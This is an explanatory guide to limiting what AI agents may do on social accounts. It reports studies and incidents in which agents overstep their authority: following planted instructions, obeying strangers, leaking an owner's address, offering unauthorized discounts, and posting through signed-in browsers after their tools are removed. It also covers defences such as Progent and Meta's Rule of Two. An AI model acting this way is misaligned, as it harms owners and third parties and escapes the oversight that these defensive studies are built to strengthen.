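Zhang and colleagues compared how often agents overstep when attackers plant instructions for them to find and when they face ordinary difficulties, using 87 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the pressure was malicious. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection (p = 0.002). The rate was higher under benign pressure for every model and harness.

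This may be because vendors have trained their models to recognise planted commands but have focused less on ordinary misunderstandings, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Attackers are still a concern. They succeeded in more than one run in six using fixed pieces of text, and a real attacker could read the agent's reply and try again.

The researchers call each source of pressure a *situational trigger* and list 14 of them. Two are malicious: a planted command, and a forged policy or approval that changes what the agent believes it may do. The other 12 are the kind of thing found in an ordinary inbox.

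Some of these triggers come from the principal's own words. An instruction can state an outcome without making clear how far it extends, as when Luo told his agent to join "other platforms". It can also have two plausible meanings. "Share this with the team" could mean sending a draft to colleagues for comment or publishing it on the team's page. An old instruction can stay in the agent's memory after the reason for it has gone. If a landlord once told an agent to say that a flat was available, it might keep saying so after a tenant had moved in. A standing setting can also contradict a current request. If someone clicks "always allow" in March and writes "check with me first" in June, the agent may still follow the March setting.

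Other triggers come from the agent's surroundings. One is an urgent or similar item next to the one the agent is meant to handle. An agent told to answer one buyer, for example, also answers the impatient buyer below. Another is a shortcut that takes fewer steps than the proper route. On a social account, the proper route might mean waiting for a group's moderator when the agent could post the same thing elsewhere at once. A third is a change in the social situation while the instruction stays the same. Answering every comment with a cheerful line is no longer appropriate once someone comments that the person in the photo has died.

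Zhang and colleagues use the term *conversational rationalization* for cases in which somebody with no authority over the agent makes an out-of-scope action sound reasonable, urgent or kind. This is the trigger that most resembles a marketplace chat, where strangers can message the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues report unsafe behaviour in 45% to 70% of tasks that involved chat. In one of those tasks, agents gave large discounts to persuasive customers who weren't entitled to them. Muse similarly appeared willing to sell below Robb's minimum, although it isn't known whether a buyer talked it into that. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) includes a case study in which a woman asked two agents she didn't own to run commands, transfer data and disclose emails that might be private. They complied with most of her requests without involving the owner.

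Telling an agent more precisely what it may do can reduce overstepping. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same programming and file-management scenarios with and without a block of text stating the limits of the user's consent. With one model in Claude Code, an agent product for programmers, the text cut overstepping from 17.1% of scenarios to none. With two other models, the rate fell from 21.1% and 15.8% to 3.9% each.

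But the researchers had hand-picked those 76 scenarios. When they varied the tasks and wording more widely, the benefit for the first of those models shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Qu and colleagues also treat the effect as a flaw in test design, because an agent that matches its actions to a written list no longer works out the limits for itself. A principal would be happy with an agent that only matches the list, but she has to think of what to put on it, and Luo would not have thought of dating sites.

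*SudoBench* found that models respond correctly much more often when told who has authorized what, though even the best still make many mistakes. It gave models the same prompt under two sets of permissions, one where they should comply and one where they should refuse. Without information about who had authorized what, every model got both versions right in fewer than 16% of pairs. With that information, the best results were 67% to 73%.

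Qu and colleagues also found that the surrounding software made a much bigger difference than it did in AuthorizationBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands, which in their setup asked before continuing. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands did barely better than the other two harnesses. The studies used different tasks and set the software up differently, so the reason for the discrepancy is hard to identify, but a product's name is clearly a poor guide to how its agents will behave.

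### Agents that asked first

In 31.8% of the AuthorizationBench runs, the agent asked the user something before it finished. It overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. The odds of an overstep, meaning its probability divided by the probability of no overstep, were 0.163 when the agent asked and 0.276 when it did not, a ratio of 0.59. After adjusting for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 0.75.

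The 7.6-point gap is an association and does not measure what an approval gate would achieve, because the agents chose when to ask. A task whose limits are easy to see may both prompt a question and be easy to get right, and the adjustment doesn't account for that. The table also shows that asking more often did not always go with overstepping less. At high effort, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 asked more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less while Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more.

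Many of the questions also came too late. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user a question. In 214 of them, every question came after the first overstep. An agent that asks after deleting a file may still be able to restore it, but if it asks after publishing a post, some people may already have read it.

The simulated user was also stricter than people are, because it refused every forbidden action the agent proposed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. In that group, 148 of the excess actions went ahead, 133 of them because the participant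 approved them when asked. Approval arguably made those actions authorized, but asking ensures only that the principal makes the decision, and she may decide badly.

### From a test rate to a week of posts

A rate of 19.2% per task adds up quickly. If five tasks are independent and each carries that risk, the chance of at least one overstep is

$$1 - (1 - 0.192)^5 \approx 0.66,$$

or about two in three. At the best configuration's rate of 10.5% it would be 43%, and at the worst configuration's 26.6% it would be 79%.

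Independence is a strong assumption, and Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. If each run had an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, about 47% of the pairings of agent and task would have had at least one in three attempts, but only 24.3% did. The 30 tasks may have been a little easier than the rest, but more likely an agent given the same task again tends to behave the same way. A seller whose agent handles 50 near-identical sales may therefore find that it gives out the address in most of them or hardly any, and he could learn a good deal about which by watching the first few. The calculation above is a better fit for five unrelated jobs.

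A bigger problem is that the 19.2% figure does not predict how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary posting. Every task is based on a case in which an agent had already gone wrong, and includes a pressure that the researchers chose because it leads agents astray. Most messages on a real account involve no such pressure. A buyer who asks "Is the lamp still for sale?", for example, gives an agent little opportunity to exceed its authority. The forbidden action was also always available in the tests, whereas on a real account the principal can remove the tool that makes it possible. The figure covers deleting things, spending money and reading private files as well as publishing.

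In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also used tasks with no attacker, and the most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The test's design affected these rates, because the researchers built a tempting shortcut into each task and normally kept the task only if at least two of eight trial runs took an unauthorized step. They describe it as a stress test, not an estimate of how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Overstepping was usually avoidable, since in 86% of the tasks they analysed at least one run finished the job without it.

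Most of the recorded oversteps involved collecting data. In one example, a user asks for a draft of a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it searches private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Nothing improper has reached an outsider yet, but if the details end up in the draft, the user has to notice that they came from someone else's mailbox before she sends it.

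Cao and colleagues also found that models which finished more tasks overstepped more, whereas AuthorizationBench found no such link. This is probably because Cao's 13 models varied far more in ability. The one with the lowest overstep rate, 2.9%, finished only 27% of its tasks, and an agent that barely gets started has few chances to overstep. Among models capable enough to be useful, the tests give little evidence that more capable ones keep to their limits better.

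Some features of AuthorizationBench lower its figure for how often agents overstep. The judge checked only for the listed actions, so an agent that overstepped in some other way counted as well behaved. No run exceeded 35 steps, so agents could not accumulate weeks of notes and permissions they only partly remembered. Zhang and colleagues also did not test OpenClaw or persistent assistants, the kind of agent many people now connect to their accounts.

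Whether an agent has exceeded its instructions also depends on how a test defines the limits. *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that use more tools than a request calls for, distinguishes what the user literally asked for from what the user would actually want. It measures only whether agents exceed the literal request, and acknowledges that doing so doesn't always displease the user, as with the booking agent's extra details. On a social account, the literal reading is the safer default because an extra sentence in public is harder to take back than an extra lookup.

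The true rate for ordinary posting could well be far below 19.2%, but even a low rate can make an overstep likely on a busy account. If an agent oversteps in 1% of conversations, independently of one another, a seller with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one overstep. A principal can get some idea of her agent's rate by having it write drafts and counting those she would have refused. She would need many drafts, because even with a true rate of 3%, a set of 100 would have about a 5% chance of containing nothing wrong.

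## Choosing which tools to grant

An agent that has no way to post can't post by mistake, even if it misreads its instructions. Removing a tool is therefore more reliable than telling the agent not to use it, so it makes sense to choose the tools before deciding which account the agent will use, how its posts will be reviewed or what records to keep.

### The principle of least privilege

The standard advice is *least privilege*, which means giving every program and every user only the privileges the job requires. It is one of eight design principles for shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their main reason was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also makes unintended uses less likely and leaves fewer programs to check after something goes wrong. If a shop connects three agents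 to its page and only one can post, the owner knows to check that one first when a wrong post appears.

In their airline example, a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the full passenger list. The airline might keep the list from the clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right manager. The clerk may be honest, but he doesn't need the list to do his job. Likewise, an AI agent doesn't need its owner's home address to post on the owner's social accounts.

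A second principle, *fail-safe defaults*, is to start with no access and add what the job needs. A missing permission stops the work, so someone soon notices, but a dangerous one that nobody remembered to remove may go unnoticed until the agent uses it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, also recommends starting with minimal scopes and asking for more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

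For a social account, the first step is to list each action the agent has to take. "Sell the bike" is too vague, because the job consists of reading messages about the listing, answering questions, agreeing a price, arranging a pickup and marking the bike as sold.

The next step is to sort those actions into six groups: reading, drafting, publishing, private messaging, deleting and changing account settings. Drafting and publishing often come as one feature, although a draft isn't sent to anyone. Robb's address and his unwanted deal both went out in private messages, which people tend to treat as safer than posts. Deleting can remove the evidence of an earlier mistake. Changing account settings is the most dangerous, because an agent that can connect apps or change permissions may be able to give itself access to all the other actions.

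Each permitted action also needs a limit on what it applies to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) separates task scoping, which covers what an agent may do, from resource scoping, which covers the data and systems it may use. An agent that may read only the messages about one bike has much less access than one that may read the whole inbox.

The principal then grants only what is on the list. *Authenticated Delegation* gives three reasons for not relying on instructions such as "never delete anything" instead: users word them badly, attackers can plant competing ones, and they are hard to audit afterwards.

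The last step is to set an expiry date. Permission to answer buyers should end when the bike is sold, and if the platform has no setting for that, a calendar reminder will do. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier permission check, because the authority may have changed since. An "always allow" button reuses an earlier approval in the same way.

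### What a platform's scopes can express

A permission scope can separate reading from posting, and on some services posting from private messaging, but scopes make few finer distinctions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of "files.read", a scope that lets software read files but doesn't specify the purpose of the task, which documents matter, who may receive the contents, how many times the software may use the permission, or that it should lapse when the task is done.

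A scope for creating posts has the same gaps. It typically has no setting to limit the topic, and the audience is usually whoever can see the account. It also can't restrict posts to true statements, because the platform's server has nothing to check the text against.

Even a precise instruction doesn't narrow the permission a user has to grant. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer a quarter of her balance at one bank to another. She has specified the amount and the destination, but she has to grant permission for transfers in general. No fixed scope could express "a quarter", because the amount depends on the balance at the time. A seller who tells her agent to ask $40 until Friday and $30 afterwards has the same problem. *Beyond OAuth* proposes using the task as the permission, so that a server accepts only the steps the task implies and nothing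 remains allowed afterwards. Platforms would have to make changes to support this.

A fixed scope can also miss repeated actions. In an early pilot for *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), an agent with a fixed scope made a legitimate payment twice. The scope allowed the payment but didn't track how many times it was made. On a social account, an agent could similarly publish a weekly post every day or send a buyer the same answer five times.

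There may not be a single smallest scope to choose. *Incomparable Minima* examined Google's published permissions for 517 of its programming interfaces. Where an operation lists several scopes, any one of them is enough, and Google leaves the choice to the developer. If one scope lets an agent send and read messages, and another lets it send and delete them, both allow sending but neither is contained in the other. The sensible choice is the scope whose extra permission would do less harm, but for most people's inboxes it isn't obvious whether that is reading or deleting.

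A valid credential gets an agent into a system but doesn't settle what it is authorized to do there, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns. *Authorization Architectures* calls the missing piece an *authorization envelope*, a record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and time window, and of how far the agent may delegate the job. For a small job, a principal can write one herself: "Reply to people who have asked about this bike, until Sunday, without using other agents." The platform won't enforce that sentence, so some other software has to.

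### Rules on each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents software of this kind, which sits between an agent and its tools and checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the call's *arguments* (the values the agent fills in, such as the recipient and the text). Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. The check is ordinary code, so a planted instruction that misleads the model has no effect on the check.

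In the Progent example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own account on Slack, a workplace chat service. A language model then proposes rules that let the agent read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model tightens the Slack rule so that messages can go only to that name. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. When the agent tries to do so, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. It returns an explanation, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

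The difficulty is that real needs and planted instructions both reach the agent as text that it reads while working. Progent deals with this by comparing the old rules with the proposed ones. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that a policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ is a *narrowing* when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, makes the comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically. Every other change is an *expansion*, which needs approval from a person or from a preset rule. As a result, the agent can't quietly acquire new powers.

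Shi and colleagues tested Progent mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the software approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user, and the agents did their tasks about as well as they did without Progent. In many of the attacks that still worked on ASB, the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to those of a legitimate tool.

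The first set of rules accounted for most of the drop in the AgentDojo rate, which was already down to 2.5% with updates switched off. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer was alert to security. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have had few updates to check.

Those tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Against Claude Sonnet 4, which is somewhat newer, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. Progent stops fewer attacks when the model already resists planted instructions well, though it reduces the success rate by a similar proportion.

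Shi and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, in which a language model picks the tools a job needs and removes the rest. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and reduced the agent's usefulness more. Because it ignored the arguments passed to each tool, it had to either remove a tool the job needed or leave that tool completely open. A principal who can set only a platform's scopes faces much the same choice.

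None of these tests covers the most common problem in the previous section, an agent that misreads an ordinary instruction. Progent may help with that, but the model that writes its rules works from the same request as the agent and can misread it too. Because Luo's request included "and other platforms", the model might well have written a rule allowing sign-ups anywhere. If Luo had written a fixed rule allowing only Moltbook, it would have kept the agent off the dating site. Progent supports such rules, and the model can't override them.

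But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because writing rules by hand is error-prone and because updates may loosen the rules when the agent reads planted text. It therefore matters who approves updates that give the agent more access.

Progent also can't prevent misuse of a tool the job requires. The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because booking a hotel was the task. The equivalent for an agent that posts is a false sentence. A rule can match patterns in text, so it can block a message that contains a street name, but it can't tell whether "Yep I'm here!" is true.

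### Matching the scopes to the task

Another approach is to limit the agent's credential to what its task needs before it starts. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this in the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The server compares the meaning of the agent's access request with the assigned task and issues a token limited to the scopes the task needs. An agent asked to summarise this week's comments would get permission to read them but not to post, even if it had requested both.

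*CAPMAS* (2026) predicts the necessary permissions from what the user typed. It trains a small language model to recognise when a request matches a function's description. The descriptions are in plain language, such as "tool to search project information based on name", because this is closer to how people write than a function's technical name. Training on 12,239 pairs took about 100 minutes on one graphics processor, so adding a new service takes little work. If the prediction includes too many permissions, the system can reduce them by *attenuation*, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* defines as giving a delegate only a limited part of one's own authority.

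However, matching can select only from the scopes a platform offers. If one scope covers every reply, even a perfect match permits every reply. The result also depends on how the user words the task. "Look after my page" could justify nearly every scope, while "tell me which comments need an answer" justifies only reading. The right scopes may also change halfway through a job. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that delegation needs a scope that software can verify and rules for keeping it up to date.

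These systems would be most useful to a company with hundreds of agents. A person with one agent and one account can do the matching herself in a few minutes if she has made the list of actions.

### Reading strangers, holding secrets and publishing

Some tools are much more dangerous together than alone. An agent that reads text from strangers, holds private data, and can publish or send messages may leak that data by following an instruction planted in the text. Anyone who can get a message to the agent therefore has a chance of obtaining what its owner told it in confidence. Removing any one of these three conditions prevents this kind of leak.

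Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models and offers the rule as a stopgap until agents can reliably detect such attacks.

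Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads an inbox and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. To prevent this, the developer can let the bot read only mail from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person check each draft before it goes out. The first option is rarely available on a social account, where much of the purpose is to hear from strangers, so the developer usually has to choose one of the other two.

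Muse had all three properties on Robb's account. It read messages from unknown buyers, it held his address, and it could send messages unsupervised because he had chosen "always allow". Meta had published its rule about eleven months earlier. The keyboard sale involved no attack, and Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, but Muse could not have sent the address without having access to it.

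The rule applies within a session because whatever an agent has read stays in the text it works from. Meta allows an agent to change configuration mid-session, for example by searching the web and then switching off communication before it opens internal systems. This is less reliable in products with a memory, because a note saved from the inbox on Monday can bring private data into Thursday's session.

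*Bounded Agents* (2026) defines the scope of an agent's permissions as $S = (R, A, D, X)$: the permitted resources, actions and kinds of data, and the pairs of actions that the agent may not combine. A principal could allow an agent to read direct messages and to publish posts, but list the pair in $X$ so that an agent that has done one can't then do the other. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent gets only the resources, actions and kinds of data that appear in both agents' scopes, and the forbidden pairs from both apply to it. Otherwise, an agent that may not publish could ask another agent to publish for it. If the software classes two actions as the same, such as a private reply and a public post, a principal can't forbid one and allow the other.

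### Browsers, command lines and Apple's new controls

An agent may still be able to post after the principal removes its posting tool. If it has a browser that is signed in to the account, it can post through the website. If it can run programs from a command line, it can contact the platform directly with any credential it finds on the computer. An agent may do this without an attacker prompting it, since Zhang and colleagues list shortcuts around obstacles among the ordinary triggers for overstepping. Progent would not stop the agent from posting through the browser, because it can't set rules for clicks on a screen. The remedy is to run the agent in a browser, and preferably on a computer, that has never been signed in to the account.

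Some permissions on a personal computer are broader still. The Straits Times' *Apple says it will flag AI requests for Mac data* explains that iPhones by default stop any app from reading another app's data, but Macs have a setting called Full Disk Access that removes this restriction if the user agrees. Shivam (2026), in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, gives backup software as one reason for the setting. A backup program may need to inspect everything on the disk to copy it. An agent with the same permission can also interpret what it finds and act on it.

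On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that granting Full Disk Access would in future take "very explicit user action". It said that some developers were using the access in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding, and that the risks would grow as agents became more capable. Apple named no developer, but the announcement came days after the dispute over whether Muse had read Jason Aten's messages. Lung (2026) reports in *Apple to tighten Mac data controls against AI agents and third-party apps* that Apple was also concerned about the people users exchange messages with.

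The details followed in November, in a test version of macOS 27.3. The important change for anyone worried about posting is to a different setting, a broad permission that Apple has split in two. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that in the previous version, this one permission let an app read and send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control other apps. Someone who granted it so that an agent could tidy up her calendar also let the agent send email. Users can now choose which apps an automation tool may control, for example Mail but not Messages, and can make an app ask each time it needs access.

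Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a new warning screen for Full Disk Access. The screen lists what the user is agreeing to, including "View History and Browser as You", but the user can still grant access.

Permissions granted before the change remain valid, so anyone who gave an agent broad access last summer has to find the setting and withdraw it. Choosing by app is also coarse for browsers, since an agent that controls a browser can presumably use every site the browser is signed in to. People may not put up with the reminders, either. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that early testers were complaining about a menu bar indicator that appears whenever one app controls another, because they can't dismiss it. An indicator that people learn to ignore doesn't meet Saltzer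 and Schroeder's principle of *psychological acceptability*, which requires protection to be easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly.

### A worked example

Suppose a potter wants an agent to sell her old kiln on Facebook Marketplace and draft a weekly post for her studio's page. In the table, "allowed" means the agent acts without asking, and "ask first" means an approval gate shows her the exact text. "Absent" means the agent lacks the tool or the information.

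| Action | Setting | Errors this prevents | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read messages about the kiln | Allowed | None | A buyer may plant an instruction |
| Read her other messages, email and contacts | Absent | Disclosure of anything in them | Disclosure of what she tells the agent herself |
| Draft the weekly post | Allowed | None, but nobody else sees a draft | Mistakes she overlooks when reading it |
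| Publish the weekly post | Ask first | Unrequested publication, and attacks she notices | False statements she doesn't recognise |
| Send one of four stock replies | Allowed until the kiln sells | Disclosure, attacks and new promises | A stock reply that is no longer true |
| Write its own reply to a buyer | Ask first | Disclosure and false statements she notices | Anything she approves in a hurry |
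| Accept an offer or arrange a pickup | Ask first | Unwanted commitments | A buyer who takes a friendly reply as a yes |
| Send her address | Absent | Disclosure of the address | She may send it to the wrong buyer |
| Comment on other people's posts, or message people who have not written | Absent | Unrequested publication and attacks there | An attack inside the weekly post |
| Delete posts or messages | Absent | Loss of the record | A wrong post stays up until she removes it |
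| Change settings or connect apps | Absent | An agent that widens its own permissions | Permissions she widens herself |
| Use a command line, or a browser signed in to her accounts | Absent | A way round the other rows | Credentials left where another tool can read them |

Stock replies reduce the operator's work the most. They might be "Yes, it's still available", the kiln's dimensions, its voltage, and "The price is in the listing". The operator sets up a tool whose only inputs are a reply number from one to four and a conversation about this listing. The agent can choose the wrong reply, but it can't type an address, invent an excuse or insult anyone. Such a list would have included Muse's "Yep still available!" but not "Yep I'm here!" The tool can also check that the listing is still open before sending a reply, which removes most of the remaining risk of a false answer. If 30 people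 write and 20 of them ask only what the stock replies cover, she has ten conversations to look at instead of 30.

Facebook's own permissions are unlikely to make these distinctions. One permission to send messages would cover the stock replies, the free replies and the address, so software on the agent's side has to enforce the differences between the rows. Someone who runs her own agent can add that software. Someone who uses a hosted agent is limited to the rules the vendor offers, and if the only choice is between "ask" and "always allow" for all messages, this seller should choose "ask".

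Free replies and offers are worth listing in separate rows even though they have the same setting. After a month, the potter may decide that the agent's replies are good enough to go out unchecked. If one row covered both, she would also be letting the agent agree prices unchecked, which is the mistake Robb unknowingly made.

For the weekly post, she can be even stricter by giving the agent no publishing tool and pasting the draft in herself. This takes her less than a minute a week, and the agent never needs a credential for the page. For a shop that posts ten times a day, pasting in each post would be tiresome, and "ask first" makes more sense.

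She should also use separate agents for the two jobs. An agent that handles both could reveal a buyer's offer in a weekly post about the kiln's sale, and following the table wouldn't prevent that. When the kiln sells, she should disconnect the selling agent from Marketplace.

### The case for full autonomy

Many people would reasonably find this arrangement fussy. A buyer who writes at midnight will often have bought something else by morning. People want an agent that works while they don't, but one that stops to ask at midnight has to wait for its owner to answer. Even Shi and colleagues, who built a system for restricting agents, say that approving every tool call "removes the benefit of using an agent". Meta concedes that its Rule of Two is hard to apply to background work, where human review is "disruptive or ineffective".

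People also can't always say in advance what a job will need. In Progent's example, it became clear that the to-do list required Slack only after the agent had opened the email. Lung reports that agents often need broad access to files and apps to work as intended. Many people seem willing to give it. More than 35 million people were using OpenAI's agent tools by the start of October 2026, up from 10 million in July, although that figure includes programmers and isn't specific to social accounts. Robb told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that he would consider turning Muse back on. He has since been trying out Grok Bot.

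The complaint that a restricted agent is barely useful applies mostly to crude restrictions. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, removing whole tools made agents worse, but rules on the arguments they could pass to tools made little difference to how many tasks they finished. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes an agent that had to decide whether a change to a land boundary was justified and shared the work among three assistants, for satellite images, survey data and law. A model trained to grant narrow permissions gave each assistant only the tools and folders its part required, and they still completed the task. This is a single case that the researchers chose as an illustration, but it shows that agents can complete a complicated job with narrow permissions.

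Whether the extra speed is worth having depends on what a mistake costs. Let $r$ be the minutes it takes to review a message, $p$ the chance that the message oversteps, $c$ the share of oversteps that the reviewer catches, and $h$ the average cost of an overstep in minutes. Review saves more than it costs when

$$p \, c \, h > r.$$

Checking a hundred messages at half a minute each takes 50 minutes. If one message in a hundred oversteps and the reviewer catches every overstep, review saves time when an overstep would take more than 50 minutes to fix on average. If the reviewer catches only half, the threshold is 100 minutes. These inputs are guesses, and the calculation ignores sales lost to slow replies. For drafts, labels and stock answers, where a mistake takes a minute to fix, full autonomy is clearly better.

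It doesn't for the keyboard sale. Usman drove for half an hour and waited for over 20 minutes. If the drive home took as long as the drive there, he, his wife and his daughter each lost about 80 minutes, or about four hours in total. Robb also faced the risk of a stranger at his door.

Autonomy saves the principal time, but a wrong post often wastes the time or damages the reputation of a buyer, a reader or a person it describes, none of whom chose to use an agent. Someone who lets an agent reorganise her own drafts, or even write her dating profile, is mostly risking her own time and reputation, which she is entitled to do. She has much less right to risk Shambaugh's reputation. If others bear the harm, her willingness to accept the risk isn't enough, and she owes it to them to at least have the agent ask first.

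The other test is whether she can undo the action. She can restore a draft or reopen a listing. She can also delete a post or withdraw a promise, but people may already have read the post or travelled across town because of the promise. Actions that are easy to undo and affect only the principal are good candidates for full autonomy. Actions that are hard to undo and affect others, such as naming a person in a public complaint, are good candidates for "absent". Letting an agent post the studio's opening hours every morning is riskier than it looks, because a wrong time is easy to correct but could still bring a customer to a locked door.

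It is easier to give an agent more access later than to undo access it has already had. The potter can start with the table as it stands and relax one row at a time as the agent's drafts prove reliable. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an owner can withdraw an agent's access later, but that there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen.

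## Choosing the account and telling readers that software is writing

The potter in the last section has settled what her selling agent may send, but she still has to decide which account it will use. The agent can post from her own account, her studio's page, or a separate account that openly belongs to the agent. Readers will interpret the same sentence differently depending on which account posts it.

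### Three places to post from

On a personal account, readers assume that the owner wrote every word, which is why Usman thought he was talking to Robb. The owner's ratings, friends and years of earlier posts also lead people to trust the agent before it has earned that trust. If it makes a mistake, the owner's reputation suffers. Disconnecting the agent is usually quick, but its old posts stay mixed in with the owner's, and she may not remember which ones she wrote.

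A separate account, labelled as automated and tied to a named person, gives readers a fair idea of what they are dealing with and someone to complain to. A bad post damages the agent's reputation first, and the owner's only to the extent that people connect the two. The name is as important as the label because an owner whom nobody can connect to the agent risks almost nothing, as MJ Rathbun's operator found.

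Withdrawing access is also simplest with a separate account. X (formerly Twitter) offers bot accounts that have no password, so nobody can log in to them. The agent's software acts through a token, which the owner can cancel without losing the account. By default this token lets the bot read posts and handle direct messages but not publish posts, and X rejects requests for further permissions. Such an account would suit an agent that answers customers. But any new account lacks a history, and a buyer may sensibly prefer a seller with ten years of good ratings.

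Readers don't expect to know which employee wrote a post on an organisation's account, so they are less likely to be wrong about the author. But they assume that the organisation stands behind the post. A refund offered on a shop's page looks like the shop's policy, and a rude reply reflects on staff who had nothing to do with it. How quickly the organisation can cut off the agent depends on who controls the connection. If a marketing firm set it up for a restaurant, the restaurant may have to reach someone at the firm on a Saturday night to stop the agent. The restaurant should keep its own administrator login and know how to disconnect the agent.

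### What the platforms allow

ConductAtlas' *LinkedIn User Agreement* quotes the May 2026 version of the agreement, which forbids members to use bots or other automated methods to access the service or send messages. The clause has no exception for bots that identify themselves, so a candid profile would not have made the account of Octavius Fabrius, the job-hunting agent, acceptable. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that LinkedIn blocked billions of automated comment attempts in a few months. The company also replaced its tool for enhancing posts with one that proofreads them without changing the writer's voice. A LinkedIn user can still have an agent draft a post elsewhere and paste it in herself.

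X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow automation on a personal account under certain conditions. The developer must describe the kinds of action the app will take, get the user's express consent, and stop as soon as the user asks. Logging in through OAuth does not by itself count as consent to automated actions. If the app's purpose or functions change substantially, the developer must ask for consent again, which is useful for agents because their vendors often add new abilities.

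Replies are more restricted. Anyone who runs an AI reply bot on X needs the company's prior written approval. The bot may reply only to people who have shown that they want to hear from it, may send only one reply per interaction, and must give them an easy way to opt out. X also bans automation that scripts its website instead of using the official interface, and may permanently suspend accounts that break this rule. An agent that signs in through a browser and clicks "Post" seems to break it, so its owner could lose her own account.

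Bluesky likewise tells developers that a bot should interact with users only if they have tagged it, although it welcomes regular automated posts on the bot's own account. Its developer guidelines count automated interactions that notify people, such as messages, follows, likes and replies, as spam. On both networks, an agent may answer people who approach it but may not contact strangers first. Bluesky's *Community Guidelines* also forbid impersonation and account sharing, but do not specify whether letting an agent use an account counts as sharing it.

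The platforms differ more on labels. X requires automated accounts that use its programming interface to carry an "Automated" label, name the operator in the profile and link to an account that a human manages. According to X's *About automated account labels*, turning on the label also shows readers which human-run account is responsible. That help page still refers to a test group, but the developer guidelines require the label, so operators should treat it as compulsory.

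Bluesky's label for automated accounts is voluntary. AT Protocol's *Build an Agent*, a developer guide for the network Bluesky runs on, recommends the label as "a best practice" and supplies the code. The guide's sample agent is a fortune teller instructed to "Never break character", so readers would do better to look for the label than to ask the agent. Bluesky Directory (2026) reported in March that the label appears on both the profile and the posts. On 31 March 2026, Reddit began showing an "[App]" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

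These labels apply to a whole account, so they don't suit a personal account where the owner writes some posts and her agent writes others. If she turns the label on, readers will think her own posts are automated, and if she leaves it off, they will think she wrote her agent's posts.

Meta's *Messenger Platform and IG Messaging API policy* covers automated chats on Messenger and Instagram. Where the law requires disclosure, the operator must disclose that a chat is automated at the start of the conversation, after a significant lapse of time, and when the chat passes from a person to software. A seller who answers a few messages herself and then leaves the rest to her agent could easily forget the last disclosure.

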